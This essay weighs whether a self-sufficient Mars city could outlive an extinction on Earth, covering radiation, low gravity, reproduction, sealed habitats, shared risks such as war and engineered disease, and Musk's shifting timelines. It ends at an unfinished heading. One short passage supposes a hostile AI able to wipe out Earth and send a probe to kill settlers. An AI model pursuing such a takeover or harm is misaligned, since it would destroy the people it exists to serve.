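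Musk has long talked about a city of about a million people. His number concerns industry, since a city has to be big enough to hold the trades and factories that the other estimates leave out. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, buys its chips, its vehicles and most of its machinery abroad, and far larger countries don't make every kind of chip they use. At Turyshev's figures per resident, a city of a million would need 30 million tonnes of equipment and 19.5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as 20 large nuclear reactors produce. It might need less per resident, because big factories are more efficient than small ones.

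Robots could reduce the number of workers needed, but the settlement would also have to replace the robots' chips and bearings. A post that must be staffed around the clock takes nearly five full-time workers, allowing for leave and training. A hundred such posts would take nearly half of a town of a thousand, not counting jobs such as teaching and cooking.

Small populations also recover slowly from bad years. In another of Turyshev's examples, births in a town of a thousand fall by a quarter for five years and then return to normal. The total population initially falls by less than 2%, but twenty years later a quarter fewer people reach working age, and that smaller generation then has fewer children. He declines to name a minimum population because it depends on who the settlers are, how many children they choose to have and what equipment they own.

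### Radiation, dust and thin air

Mars has less than 1% of Earth's air pressure and no global magnetic field, so radiation from space reaches the ground. Measurements by the Curiosity rover imply a dose of about 232 millisieverts a year, roughly a hundred times what people get from natural sources on Earth. An unshielded settler would pass 600 millisieverts, NASA's career limit for astronauts, in under three years, although the rover's figure and the limit are based on slightly different measures of dose. Solar storms can add a large dose within hours, so settlers also need a heavily shielded shelter nearby.

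Rock shields settlers from radiation only if it is thick. About ten centimetres would raise the modelled dose to 295 millisieverts, because cosmic rays release showers of other particles when they hit rock. Turyshev uses 10 millisieverts a year as a design target, but does not claim that this dose would be safe for children or over a lifetime. Meeting the target takes more than two metres of solid rock or about four metres of loose soil, which comes to 63,000 tonnes for each hectare of roof. Settlers who slept and worked under three metres of rock could spend about 272 hours a year outdoors, or 45 minutes a day, and stay within the target. A settlement could therefore meet the target with enough digging, but its people would live mostly underground and leave most outdoor work to machines.

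The thin air outside is a more immediate danger. A hole ten centimetres square in a room of 1,000 cubic metres would let out a fifth of the air in two or three minutes. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth, so the people inside would have to detect the leak, seal the room and reach a separate shelter without help from Earth.

Martian soil is a problem for farming because it contains perchlorates, salts that can harm the thyroid. They made up about 0.5% of the soil the Phoenix lander sampled. In one experiment, researchers removed nearly all the perchlorate from imitation Martian soil by heating it to 470°C, or by washing it three times and distilling the water. They also tried microbes that break the salts down, but the microbes nearly stopped working after three rounds. Settlers could avoid much of the problem by growing crops in water.

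Fine dust clings to suits and seals, wears out machinery and gets into the lungs. NASA's standard for breathing Martian dust covers exposures of up to 30 days, and there is no equivalent for someone who grows up on Mars.

The Martian atmosphere can supply oxygen and nitrogen. MOXIE, an experiment on the Perseverance rover, made oxygen from atmospheric carbon dioxide, at a peak rate of 12 grams an hour. A town of 1,000 people would breathe about 35 kilograms an hour. If it recycled 98% of that, it would need to make only 0.7 kilograms an hour, about 58 times MOXIE's peak rate. The atmosphere could also replace the roughly five tonnes of nitrogen that Turyshev's town would lose each year through leaks and airlocks. The gas plants look manageable compared with the industry needed to maintain them.

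### Living at 38% of Earth's gravity

The only people who have lived in partial gravity are the twelve Apollo astronauts who landed on the Moon, and none stayed much longer than three days. What is known about longer stays comes from weightlessness, which is harsher than Martian gravity. In one study of 17 astronauts, nine had not fully regained their shinbone density a year after returning to Earth. In another, six of 11 had stagnant or reversed blood flow in a neck vein after about fifty days in orbit, and one developed a clot. Researchers can't simply interpolate between Earth and orbit to predict the effects of Mars's gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, because bone, blood and balance may each respond differently.

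Spinning animals in orbit can imitate partial gravity. In a 2026 experiment by Tsuji and colleagues, mice living at 0.33 of Earth's gravity lost some muscle function, though less than weightless mice did, while mice at 0.67 kept both their muscle function and their normal mix of muscle fibres. Mars's gravity, at 0.38 of Earth's, is much closer to the lower level. In experiments at lunar gravity, one sixth of Earth's, mice kept the mass of a calf muscle but its fibres changed type, so muscle size alone is a poor measure of the effects of low gravity. Part of their thigh bones also held almost 30% less spongy inner bone than those of mice on the ground.

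These results make it likely that adults on Mars would lose some strength and bone, though exercise might limit the loss. No one knows how serious the loss would be after forty years, or how a child's skeleton would develop if it never carried its full Earth weight. If Martian gravity proved too weak, settlers could spend time in a large centrifuge. At two turns a minute, it would need a radius of about 207 metres and a floor tilted by 68 degrees to give Earth's gravity. The settlement would have to keep the centrifuge running and eventually rebuild it.

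### Children and grandchildren

A settlement that can't produce healthy adults who have healthy children of their own will die out, however good its factories are. No mammal has yet completed that cycle in space. *Development of mouse preimplantation embryos in space* describes an early attempt in which male and female rats went into orbit together to mate. None produced offspring, though two of the five females showed signs of early pregnancy when researchers examined them afterwards.

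Scientists have since studied separate steps. *Effects of gravity, microgravity or microgravity simulation on early mouse embryogenesis* (Ruden and Rappolee, 2024) reviews the first two experiments on mouse embryos in real weightlessness, which showed that early development can happen there. In the later experiment, two-cell embryos on the space station grew within four days into blastocysts, the stage just before an embryo attaches to the womb. That is encouraging, but attachment, pregnancy, birth and growing up all come after that stage.

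Experiments on Earth that simulate weightlessness have found problems even earlier. According to National Geographic's *Can Humans Get Pregnant in Space?*, fewer sperm found their way through tiny channels modelled on the female reproductive tract, although those that did seemed to be of higher quality. Longer exposure slowed embryo growth and left embryos with fewer cells. Several astronauts have had healthy babies after returning to Earth, but those births provide little evidence about pregnancy during a flight.

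Chinese researchers studied an earlier stage, the cells from which eggs and sperm form. *Chinese scientists have bad news on having babies in space* (Shi Huang, 2026) describes how they turned human embryonic stem cells into these germ cells in orbit for the first time. *El sueño de tener hijos en Marte* (Parolari, 2026) reports that they got about half the normal number and that the precursors of sperm developed more slowly. Parolari adds that the results don't prove reproduction beyond Earth is impossible. Cells in a small device may behave differently from cells in a body, and the experiment took place in orbit, not in Martian gravity.

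Frozen cells seem to survive spaceflight well. Kyoto University's *Space mice babies* (2025) reports that sperm-producing stem cells from mice, kept frozen on the space station for six months, later produced offspring that looked normal and had no abnormal DNA patterns. Baisas, in *Earth welcomes baby mice from space*, cautions that long-term harm can't be ruled out until scientists know the lifespans and fertility of these mice and their descendants. Other researchers have bred mice on Earth from freeze-dried sperm that spent almost six years in orbit. These results support the idea of a Martian sperm bank, but they don't test pregnancy on Mars, because all the mothers were on Earth.

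The newest whole-animal experiment is the most worrying. Female mice that spent 42 days on the space station bred about as well after their return as mice that had stayed on the ground. But their offspring and grandoffspring had fewer and smaller litters than normal, as Live Science's *Spaceflight may harm the reproductive system of astronauts' kids and grandkids* reported in September 2026. Checking only whether the returning mice could get pregnant would have missed this effect.

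The cause is uncertain. The daughters grew from egg cells that had been in space, so radiation or weightlessness could have damaged them directly. The granddaughters had no such exposure, which suggests an inherited effect, but the stress of launch and landing or changes in the mothers' wombs might also explain the pattern. Mice on Mars would live in 38% of Earth's gravity, which might protect them, but they would be exposed for a lifetime instead of six weeks, which might make the damage worse.

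Proving that reproduction is safe would take large experiments. Turyshev estimates that a study needs at least 69 independent animals per group to show that Martian and Earth gravity give results within half a standard deviation of each other, a margin he chose only as an illustration. Testing six levels of gravity in both sexes would take 828 animals. Even if 300 human births produced no cases of a particular defect, its true rate could still be about 1%. Researchers would also have to follow the children until they had children of their own, which more funding could not speed up. Unlike their parents, the children could not consent to the risk.

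### Sealed habitats on Earth

Attempts to live in closed systems on Earth have had mixed results. In 1991 eight volunteers entered Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of farmland and miniature ecosystems in Arizona, for two years. Oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14% within 16 months, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen faster than expected. The designers had also not accounted for the building's concrete, which absorbed the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off before plants could turn it back into oxygen.

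In the Lunar Palace 365 experiment in Beijing, volunteers lived for 370 days among crops and recycling equipment. The system recycled all the oxygen and water they used, and 98.2% of materials overall. This is strong evidence that a small crew can live for a year while recycling nearly all of its air, water and food. However, the crew did not have to make lamps, pumps or medicines, all of which the city could supply, so the experiment barely tested whether a settlement could replace its own equipment.

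Isolation is harder on some people than on others. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, and their sleep and behaviour changed in very different ways. The organisers had selected the six men, whereas a settlement would have to support everyone born there, however well they tolerated isolation.

A longer trial would help, but direct experience builds confidence slowly. Suppose the illustrative 0.9 for q, the chance that the settlement outlives Earth's population, means a 90% chance of lasting a century. Showing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about 2,800 years of habitat operation without a catastrophic failure, added up across habitats of the same kind. Showing a 99% chance would take about 30,000 years. Engineers of nuclear plants and aircraft handle the same difficulty by testing each part, studying how failures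 spread and adding independent safeguards. Settlers would have to do the same, so any value of q would depend heavily on their models of what could go wrong.

### Telling an outpost from a settlement

A settlement can go a long time without ships by using up its stores, so how long it has managed alone is weak evidence of independence. Better evidence would be a long cut-off in which the settlers replaced their essential equipment more than once and ended with their stores as full as at the start. Turyshev also counts expert advice, software approval and instrument checks from Earth as support, so a fair trial would have to cut those off too. A settlement counts as self-sufficient only if it meets every requirement in the right-hand column.

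| What to check | Supplied outpost | Self-sufficient settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Air, water and food | Stores and recycling last until the next ship | Local production covers every loss and refills the stores after a breakdown |
| Equipment | Ships bring replacements | Local factories replace equipment as fast as it wears out, including their own machines |
| Medicines, chips, seals and catalysts | Ships bring them, and settlers keep a stockpile | Settlers make them, or substitutes that work, from local materials |
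| Power | Solar panels or reactor fuel come from Earth | Settlers make new panels or fuel themselves |
| Knowledge | Specialists on Earth advise, update software and check instruments | People on Mars do all of this and train their successors |
| Medical care | Serious cases wait for supplies or go home | Local staff handle births, surgery and long illnesses with local supplies |
| Population | New arrivals replace people who leave or die | Children born on Mars grow up healthy and have healthy children |
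| Proof | It has survived a missed delivery | It has renewed its essential equipment more than once, with no cargo or advice from Earth |

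## Working out which disasters would also reach Mars

Even a fully self-sufficient settlement could die in the same disaster that kills everyone on Earth. Engineers call it a correlated failure when one cause destroys both the original and the backup. The chance that the settlement lives on after everyone on Earth has died, q, is lower when more of the danger to Earth would also reach Mars.

### Two worlds and their shared dangers

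Suppose that Earth and Mars each have a 1% chance of losing all their people in a given century. If the risks were independent, the chance of losing both populations in the same century would be 1 in 10,000. If half of each planet's risk came from causes that strike both together, the chance would be about 1 in 200.

| Share of the danger that strikes both worlds | Chance of losing both in a century | Chance that Mars survives if Earth dies (q) |
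|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.1 |

The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes the usual case for spreading to other worlds in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He points out that Earth's biosphere is a single system, and that "uniqueness is always more fragile than multiplicity". The table shows how much this argument depends on the worlds facing separate dangers. If they shared no causes of disaster, settling a third world would lower the chance of losing everyone to one in a million, but if half the danger were shared, the chance would stay at about 0.5% however many worlds people settled.

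A young settlement would also be frailer than Earth, so q is roughly the share of Earth-killing disasters that can't reach Mars, multiplied by the chance that the settlement survives its own accidents. If the settlement had a 10% chance of failing by itself in the century after Earth's population died, the three values of q would drop to about 0.9, 0.45 and 0.09. It would reach the illustrative q of 0.9 only if no disaster that killed Earth's population could reach Mars. Turyshev himself lists shared pathogens, software, command systems, conflict and astronomical events as possible common causes.

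Only disasters that kill everyone on Earth count towards q, and such disasters are unusual. Thorstad has said that Covid would probably not have reached Mars, but Covid also left nearly everyone on Earth alive. A disease that killed everyone on Earth would have got into every refuge, so it would spread to isolated people unusually well. A nuclear winter that killed everyone would differ from a milder one mainly in the amount of soot, which can't cross space.

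### Nuclear war

Fallout and famine from a nuclear war on Earth would stay there, so the war could kill self-sufficient settlers on Mars only if somebody attacked them or they fought one another.

Today's long-range missiles can travel between continents in about half an hour, but they are too slow to escape Earth's gravity. An attacker would have to put warheads on interplanetary rockets, probably the kind that carry settlers and cargo, and either wait for a launch window or burn far more fuel. The Space Review notes that the distance between Earth and Mars varies from 54.6 to 401 million kilometres, whereas France and Germany always share a border. If war broke out just after a launch window closed, the next one would open about two years later, when the attacking country might no longer have a working launch site.

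News of the war would reach Mars within 22 minutes, and a warhead launched afterwards would probably take months to arrive. Settlers could use that time to move people and spare parts into separate shelters. Mars's thin air would carry only a weak blast wave, and several metres of soil would protect a buried town from heat and radiation, so the attacker would need an accurate hit on every site. A single hit could still kill a settlement that had only one site or one power plant. Settlers would also have little warning if the attacker had hidden a weapon in cargo, or hostile software in their machines, before the war began.

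Few countries would have a reason to go to the trouble of attacking Mars. Rendall argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that great distances make war pointless as well as difficult. He supposes that Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight because they have so little to do with each other. He compares settled planets to Europe and the Americas in the past.

Once European countries had colonies overseas, their wars spread to those colonies. Less than four weeks after Britain entered the First World War, New Zealand troops occupied German Samoa, where Germany had a radio station that its warships could use. A war on Earth could likewise make enemies of an American town and a Chinese town on Mars, and they would be too close together for distance to protect them from each other.

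A war could also begin over Mars. In 1754 French troops and British colonists clashed in the Ohio valley, and two years later their countries were fighting the Seven Years' War in Europe. Governments might quarrel over Martian ice or landing sites, which would raise p, the chance of extinction on Earth, as well as lower q. A settlement with several independent sites and no part in the quarrel would probably outlive a nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth, but one divided between the warring countries would have a much worse chance.

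### Engineered disease

A voyage to Mars takes about six months, so if a passenger boarded with a disease that causes symptoms within weeks, people would fall ill on the way and the settlers could keep them out of the town. The settlers would need a separate habitat, with its own air and water, where new arrivals could wait. Without one, they might have to choose between exposing everybody and leaving the passengers to die, because the ship could not just return to Earth.

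Ships would leave for Mars only during launch windows, so most outbreaks would begin when nobody was about to depart. Quarantine would fail if infected passengers mixed with the settlers before anyone knew the disease existed.

The chance that a disease reaches Mars before anyone detects it depends on how long it spreads unnoticed on Earth. Suppose that one fleet leaves every 26 months, the trip takes six months, and any fleet that leaves after the disease's release carries it. If doctors on Earth discover the disease D months after its release, the settlers can isolate anyone still in flight on arrival, but a fleet that left more than six months before the discovery will already have landed. For D between 6 and 32 months, the chance that an infected fleet has already landed is (D − 6)/26. If the settlers always isolated new arrivals for another six months, the 6 in the formula would become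 12.

| Months before anyone on Earth notices the disease | Chance it is already in the settlement, with the voyage as the only quarantine | Chance with six more months of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 23% | 0% |
| 24 | 69% | 46% |
| 36 | 100% | 92% |

Real percentages would be lower for a disease that had infected only a few people when the ships left. Doctors identified Covid within about two months of the first cases, so by this reckoning a settlement could have kept it out. They recognised AIDS in 1981, decades after HIV began spreading among people, and no practical quarantine would have stopped it. HIV spreads slowly because it passes mainly through sex and blood. An airborne disease that stayed hidden as long would be much more dangerous to both worlds. Routine genetic sequencing on Earth would help protect Mars by detecting new diseases sooner.

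Quarantine also has to cover cargo. Ćirković notes that many germs infect more than one species and some can cause disease in both plants and animals. The settlers would need to isolate seeds and crop samples as carefully as they isolate new arrivals. A self-sufficient settlement could refuse a suspicious shipment, as American Samoa turned ships away in 1918, but one that still needed medicines from Earth might have to accept it.

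Thorstad doubts that any of this would stop people who were trying to kill everyone and could design and release a pandemic deadly enough to do so on Earth. They could time the attack to suit a launch window and deliberately infect travellers to Mars. In a discussion of his argument, he added that a pandemic that visibly sickened people over weeks or months would give some of them time to escape. He thought a virus that silently infected everyone before doing any harm was a more plausible route to extinction. He considered this unlikely, but saw no reason to be sure that people capable of it couldn't also infect a few travellers to Mars.

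One reply is that much of the estimated risk from engineered pandemics comes from accidents. No one would be trying to spread a germ that escaped from a laboratory, so it would reach Mars only if a ship happened to carry an infected person or a contaminated object.

The reply is stronger for outbreaks than for extinctions. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents are nine times as common as deliberate attacks, but that one accident in 10,000 would kill everyone on Earth, compared with one attack in 100. Attacks would then cause about 92% of extinctions despite making up only 10% of outbreaks. Attacks could be deadlier because attackers could seek out refuges, whereas a germ that escaped by accident would have to reach every refuge by chance. So people who think that extinction by disease would almost certainly be deliberate should choose a low q, even if they expect most outbreaks to be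 accidents.

A settlement would still make the attackers' task harder, because they would have to infect Mars as well as Earth before anybody detected the disease. The extra time needed to reach Mars would give scientists more chances to detect it.

Mars would offer its best protection against an accidental release of something like mirror bacteria. Although closing a harbour might not keep the bacteria off an island, they could reach Mars only on a spacecraft. No spacecraft would leave after everyone on Earth had died, so the settlers would stay safe unless one had already brought the bacteria. But the bacteria could spread unnoticed in soil for a long time before anyone fell ill, in which case the risk to Mars would be closer to that in the lower rows of the table.

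### Settlements that cut themselves off

In *The Precipice*, Ord concluded that settling other planets would not be enough to eliminate existential risk. He argued that a world is somewhat more likely to suffer disease, war, tyranny or the permanent adoption of bad values if another world already has. He thought a few dangers would probably strike every world if they struck one. His examples were AI with the wrong goals and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached.

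Rendall replies that a threat has to be received as well as sent. Some groups would settle new planets to get away from Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others might go specifically to preserve humanity. He expects many of them to isolate themselves on purpose. He admits that some messages would still get through, since even twentieth-century totalitarian governments couldn't stop everyone from listening to foreign radio. But if there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to succeed in isolating themselves.

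His argument therefore gives much less support to a single city. If each of ten settlements had an independent 20% chance of isolating itself well enough, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 89%. The first city on Mars would also be unlikely to isolate itself, because it would have spent decades taking in people and goods from Earth.

Christopher Lankhof argues in *Security Among The Stars*, an essay on space settlement and extinction, that the precautions needed to keep a disaster from spreading between settlements cost money, so a more secure settlement is harder to run at a profit. Frequent trade with Earth might pay for a Mars city's growth but also give germs and hostile software more ways in.

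Settlers could limit the danger while still receiving news from Earth by radio. They could refuse passengers during an outbreak and run their air and power plants on software that people on Mars had written and checked. Turyshev recommends several different control systems, with independent ways to return machines to a safe state. These measures would protect a city against many accidents and attacks, but a determined enemy might already have agents there.

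Musk, Ord and Rendall also raise AI. Rendall thinks isolated settlements with their own powerful AI might hold out against a hostile one, but a commenter on his essay objects that an AI able to wipe out Earth could send a probe to kill the settlers. Lankhof counts rogue AI among the hazards that settling Mars would not change. Distance would probably be a weak defence against an AI that wanted to kill everyone, so q should be low for that threat.

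### Dangers the project might create

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that using space as a route for long-range missiles has already made catastrophic nuclear war more likely, and that colonies on other worlds would also pose severe threats to humanity. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, he lists six such threats, including "malefic geopolitics", "natural threat amplification" and "restraint reversal".

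Deudney's geopolitical worry is war between worlds. He compares a settled solar system to a Polynesia whose islands have hydrogen bombs, and expects faster ships to reduce the protection that distance gives. Rendall answers that a weapon able to destroy an island doesn't matter if nobody can deliver it, and matters less if delivery takes long enough for the islanders to prepare.

Deudney also warns that giant lasers might one day strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. Rendall isn't sure whether beam weapons could work between stars. Even hitting Mars would be very hard, because light beams spread. A near-infrared laser with a ten-metre mirror would illuminate a circle about 13 kilometres wide on Mars at its closest approach. Lighting that circle as brightly as strong sunlight on Earth would take about 140 gigawatts, the output of more than a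 hundred large nuclear reactors. A hundred-metre mirror would concentrate the same power on a hundredth of the area, so a much richer civilization might be able to build such a weapon. Solar panels and radiators on the surface would then be easier targets than people living under several metres of soil.

Asteroid impact is the natural threat that people could make worse, because anyone who learned to steer asteroids could aim one at Earth. In 2022 NASA showed that a small asteroid can be moved when its DART spacecraft hit one about 160 metres across and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by 33 minutes. An asteroid ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, has roughly 250,000 times the volume. Nobody could move one that large today, but a society that mined asteroids for centuries might learn how.

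Restraint reversal means losing the limits people have placed on dangerous technology. A Martian city might allow research that governments on Earth had banned. If scientists there built mirror bacteria, for example, a returning ship could bring them to Earth, and the ban, which depended on every laboratory obeying it, would have failed.

The Space Review criticises Deudney for applying theories about countries on one planet to worlds with a constantly changing distance between them, without showing how to adapt the theories. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes the dangers of interplanetary war and tyranny seriously but argues that people could reduce them. This seems reasonable for Mars, since ships from Earth could carry weapons as well as settlers, but governments could agree on inspections before there was a city to fight over.

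Drawing on Deudney's work, the philosopher Émile Torres makes the broader claim in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* that spreading through the universe could make human annihilation more likely. As people moved from Mars to planets around other stars, their descendants would become different species with different cultures, politics and religions. No central government could keep the peace over such distances. Each group would have to fear attack by the others, and Torres expects this fear to cause constant conflict. Torres concludes that the longer people delay colonization, the better.

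Ćirković replies that Torres treats different kinds of settlement as if they were one. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system but years between stars, so divergence and isolation are much more plausible for interstellar settlements. He calls the idea that a Mars colony would lead to new species and deadly conflict "unsupported". He also argues that humanity would become more diverse even if everyone stayed on Earth, where aggressive groups could reach their enemies more easily.

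Ćirković has a better case than Torres about Mars, because people there would be in regular contact with Earth for a long time and one city is very different from the many alien civilizations Torres describes. But his claim that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage concerns attacks across interstellar distances, and Mars is only months away. In *The nutshell kings*, Ćirković (2022) accepts that people could use smaller weapons in a war between planets, but he thinks it would be hypocritical to worry about such distant wars when existing weapons already threaten a humanity confined to one planet. This is a fair answer to fears about the far future, but a weaker one to Deudney, who also worries about today's rockets and missiles.

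Any danger the project creates must be subtracted from its benefit, as Turyshev insists. With his illustrative values, the settlement lowers the chance that humanity dies out by 0.63 percentage points. If building it also created a 0.63% chance of a war that killed everyone on both worlds, it would have no net benefit.

The result changes if the new danger threatens only Earth. In the same example, 37% of the disasters that kill everyone on Earth also end the species, because they happen before the settlement is ready or when it fails. Building the settlement could therefore raise the chance of extinction on Earth from 1% to 2.7% without making the end of humanity more likely. Judging that trade only by whether the species survives ignores the deaths of billions of people, so hardly anyone on Earth would accept it. Turyshev treats safety and consent as limits on what planners may do, which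 rules out such a trade.

### A range for each threat

Nobody has measured q for any threat, and the ranges below are rough judgements. They assume a settlement that is already self-sufficient and has a 90% chance of surviving its own accidents over the following century, so none goes above 0.9.

| Cause of extinction on Earth | Range for q | What makes it higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or supervolcano | About 0.9 | The settlement's own accidents are almost the only danger |
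| Nuclear war | 0.6 to 0.9 | Lower if the warring countries both have towns on Mars |
| Engineered disease, released by accident | 0.7 to 0.9 | Lower if the disease spreads unnoticed for more than a year |
| Engineered disease, released deliberately | 0.1 to 0.6 | Lower if the attackers also plan to reach Mars |
| War between Earth and Mars | 0 to 0.5 | Depends on whether anyone can hit every Martian site |
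| Hostile AI | 0 to 0.2 | Depends on whether it would pursue people beyond Earth |

Natural disasters have the highest values of q but contribute very little to p. For nuclear war and engineered disease together, the right q depends on how much each adds to the danger. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times more likely than engineered disease to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which implies a q between about 0.6 and 0.9. Ord's estimates give engineered disease 33 times the weight of nuclear war, which implies a q of about 0.4 to 0.75 if half of the extinctions by disease would be deliberate, and about 0.2 to 0.65 if nine in ten would be.

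With Turyshev's illustrative values for p and the readiness date, a q of 0.5 would reduce the settlement's benefit from 0.63 to 0.35 percentage points, and a q of 0.2 would reduce it to 0.14.

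## Comparing the readiness date with the danger period

The ranges for q assume that the settlement can already live without Earth when everyone on Earth dies. If the catastrophe came earlier, the settlers would survive only until an essential supply ran out. Premise 4, that the settlement can be ready in time, therefore depends on when the settlement becomes self-sufficient and when the catastrophe happens, and nobody knows either date. The main objection to the premise, that a settlement finished after the catastrophe prevents nothing, is true, so the dispute is about how much of the danger will come after the readiness date.

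### Counting only the danger that comes afterwards

Turyshev gives a formula for this. Take each year in turn, multiply the chance that the catastrophe strikes in that year by the value of q in that year, and add up the results:

reduction in the chance that humanity dies out = the sum, over all years, of (chance that the catastrophe strikes in that year) × (q in that year)

While the settlement still depends on Earth, q is close to zero. His example treats it as exactly zero, so those years add nothing to the sum, however dangerous they are.

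For illustration, he assumes a 1% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over 100 years, readiness after 30 years, and a q of 0.9 from then on. The first 30 years add nothing to the sum. Each of the other 70 carries a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, and the settlement would survive nine-tenths of those catastrophes, so the sum is 70 × 0.01% × 0.9, or 0.63 percentage points. Ignoring the building time would give 1% × 0.9, or 0.90 points.

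The delay reduces the benefit much more if the danger comes early. Suppose the same 1% falls entirely within the next 50 years, a 0.02% chance each year. A settlement ready after 20 years covers the remaining 30 and gives 0.54 points. One ready after 30 years gives 0.36, and one that takes 50 years or more gives nothing. The last column of the table assumes instead that the danger continues at 1% a century for three centuries. All results are in percentage points, with q at 0.9.

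| Settlement ready after | 1% over the next 50 years | 1% over the next 100 years | 1% a century for 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.54 | 0.72 | 2.5 |
| 30 years | 0.36 | 0.63 | 2.4 |
| 50 years | 0 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 100 years | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The formula doesn't require a single readiness date, because q in any year can include the chance that the settlement is ready by then. Suppose the settlement has a 25% chance of becoming ready in 30 years, a 25% chance of becoming ready in 60, and a 50% chance of not being ready this century. If the 1% is spread evenly over the century, the benefit is 0.25 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.36, or about 0.25 percentage points. A settlement certain to be ready in 70 years would have a slightly larger benefit.

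Governments also can't wait for a clear warning before they start building. Turyshev points out that the project takes decades, so a few years' notice would help only if the independent settlement already existed.

### Forecasts of a self-sufficient city

Musk's forecasts have changed a good deal. In a 2017 article in *New Space*, based on a 2016 talk in Mexico, he estimated that moving a million settlers, a hundred to a ship, would take 10,000 trips. He thought this would take 20 to 50 launch windows, which he rounded to 40 to 100 years from the first ship's departure. In 2020, aged 49, he thought the city would probably not become self-sustaining in his lifetime.

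In 2025 he shortened the time to 25 or 30 years, provided the tonnage going to Mars grew steeply at every launch window. There are only about 14 launch windows in thirty years. If a million people had to arrive and the number of passengers doubled at every window, about 60 people would travel in the first and half a million in the last. At a hundred people to a ship, the last window would need 5,000 ships. Six and a half years before the end, the city would have only an eighth of its final population, so an interruption late in the project would leave it far short of a million.

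In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had turned to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He thought this might take less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take "20+ years", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). He gave the survival of civilization as his reason and said the Moon was faster. A ship can leave for the Moon at almost any time and arrive in days, so engineers could replace a faulty part there within weeks. A replacement on Mars might have to wait for the next launch window. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* (2026) suggests other motives. SpaceX owes NASA a version of Starship, its giant reusable rocket, that can land astronauts on the Moon, and Musk has talked of making and launching satellites there. He expected to resume work towards Mars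 in five to seven years.

By July Musk was more hopeful. Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, reports that he expected thousands of people to go to the Moon and Mars within ten years. He also hoped to take tens of thousands to a lunar base, which he admitted was a rather outrageous number when only a dozen or so people had ever been to the Moon. According to TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, he aimed to land people on Mars within five years and to have thousands there in 10 to 12. This seems hard to reconcile with the February timetable, when he didn't expect to resume the work for at least five years. Even thousands of people on Mars would be an outpost for as long as ships had to bring their equipment.

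Other forecasters have been more cautious. In January 2016, answering questions for his BBC Reith Lectures, Hawking said that people would not establish self-sustaining colonies in space for at least a hundred years and would have to be very careful until then. He thought the chance of a disaster in any one year was low but would add up to near certainty over the next thousand or ten thousand years. In October 2026, Turyshev wrote that the completion of an independent settlement "cannot yet be dated".

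| Forecast made | By | Time to a self-sufficient settlement | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Hawking | At least 100 years | 2116 or later |
| 2017 | Musk | 40 to 100 years after the first ship leaves | About 2069 to 2129, if the first ship leaves around the start of 2029 |
| October 2020 | Musk | Probably not in his lifetime | None given |
| 2025 | Musk | 25 to 30 years | 2050 to 2055 |
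| February 2026 | Musk | 20 years or more | 2046 or later |
| October 2026 | Turyshev | No date possible yet | None |

Hawking did not explain his estimate of a century, and he gave it before Starship had flown. But Musk's shorter forecasts assume that everything grows as fast as he hoped, which makes them closer to targets than to predictions. The starting point of the 30-year illustration is near the optimistic end of the table.

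### Missed landings and the state of Starship

Musk's dates for the first landing on Mars are easier to check, because several have passed. Scientific American reports that he suggested in 2016 that a landing could happen by 2018, and later moved the date to 2022. In 2025 he aimed to send five uncrewed Starships carrying Tesla robots in 2026. According to TMTPost, he still hoped in July 2026 to send the first supplies to Mars by the end of the year.

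The German broadcaster DW reported around the time of the stock-market listing that SpaceX planned the first uncrewed voyages by 2030. After the present launch window, the next two fall around the end of 2028 and in early 2031, so SpaceX has one chance to meet that date. A ship launched then would land in 2029. In 2016 the first landing was expected around 2018, so it has slipped by at least a decade.

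However, SpaceX has often succeeded, though late, at things no other company had done, and Starship made real progress in 2026. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September and released 26 communications satellites. On the next flight, which began on 13 November, the ship spent more than 20 hours in space, restarted an engine to leave orbit and flew back to Texas, where the launch tower caught a returning ship in its mechanical arms for the first time. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, the rocket's lower stage, on that flight, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

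These flights tested the trip to Earth orbit and back. To reach Mars with a useful load, a Starship must also refuel in orbit from other ships, keep working through a voyage of about six months and land in Mars's very thin atmosphere. No Starship had done any of these things by mid-November. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, wrote in October that Starship "still has major capabilities to demonstrate" before it can fly complete missions to the Moon and Mars.

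Musk forecast in August that Starship would probably be flying at least once a day within a year, according to Wall's *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month* (2026). The flights of September and November were 46 days apart. SpaceX was less confident in its stock-market filing, where it warned investors that settling the Moon and Mars would depend on unproven technology and that the business might never be profitable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so helps protect them from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX privately expects to fail.

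If Musk gets even part of the way to daily flights, launching cargo may no longer be the main difficulty. Turyshev's town of 1,000 would need about 39 shiploads of replacement equipment at every launch window if it made none of its own. If we assume for illustration that each ship needs ten tanker flights to fill its fuel tanks, that comes to about 430 launches every 26 months, or one every two days.

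### The slowest chain of tasks

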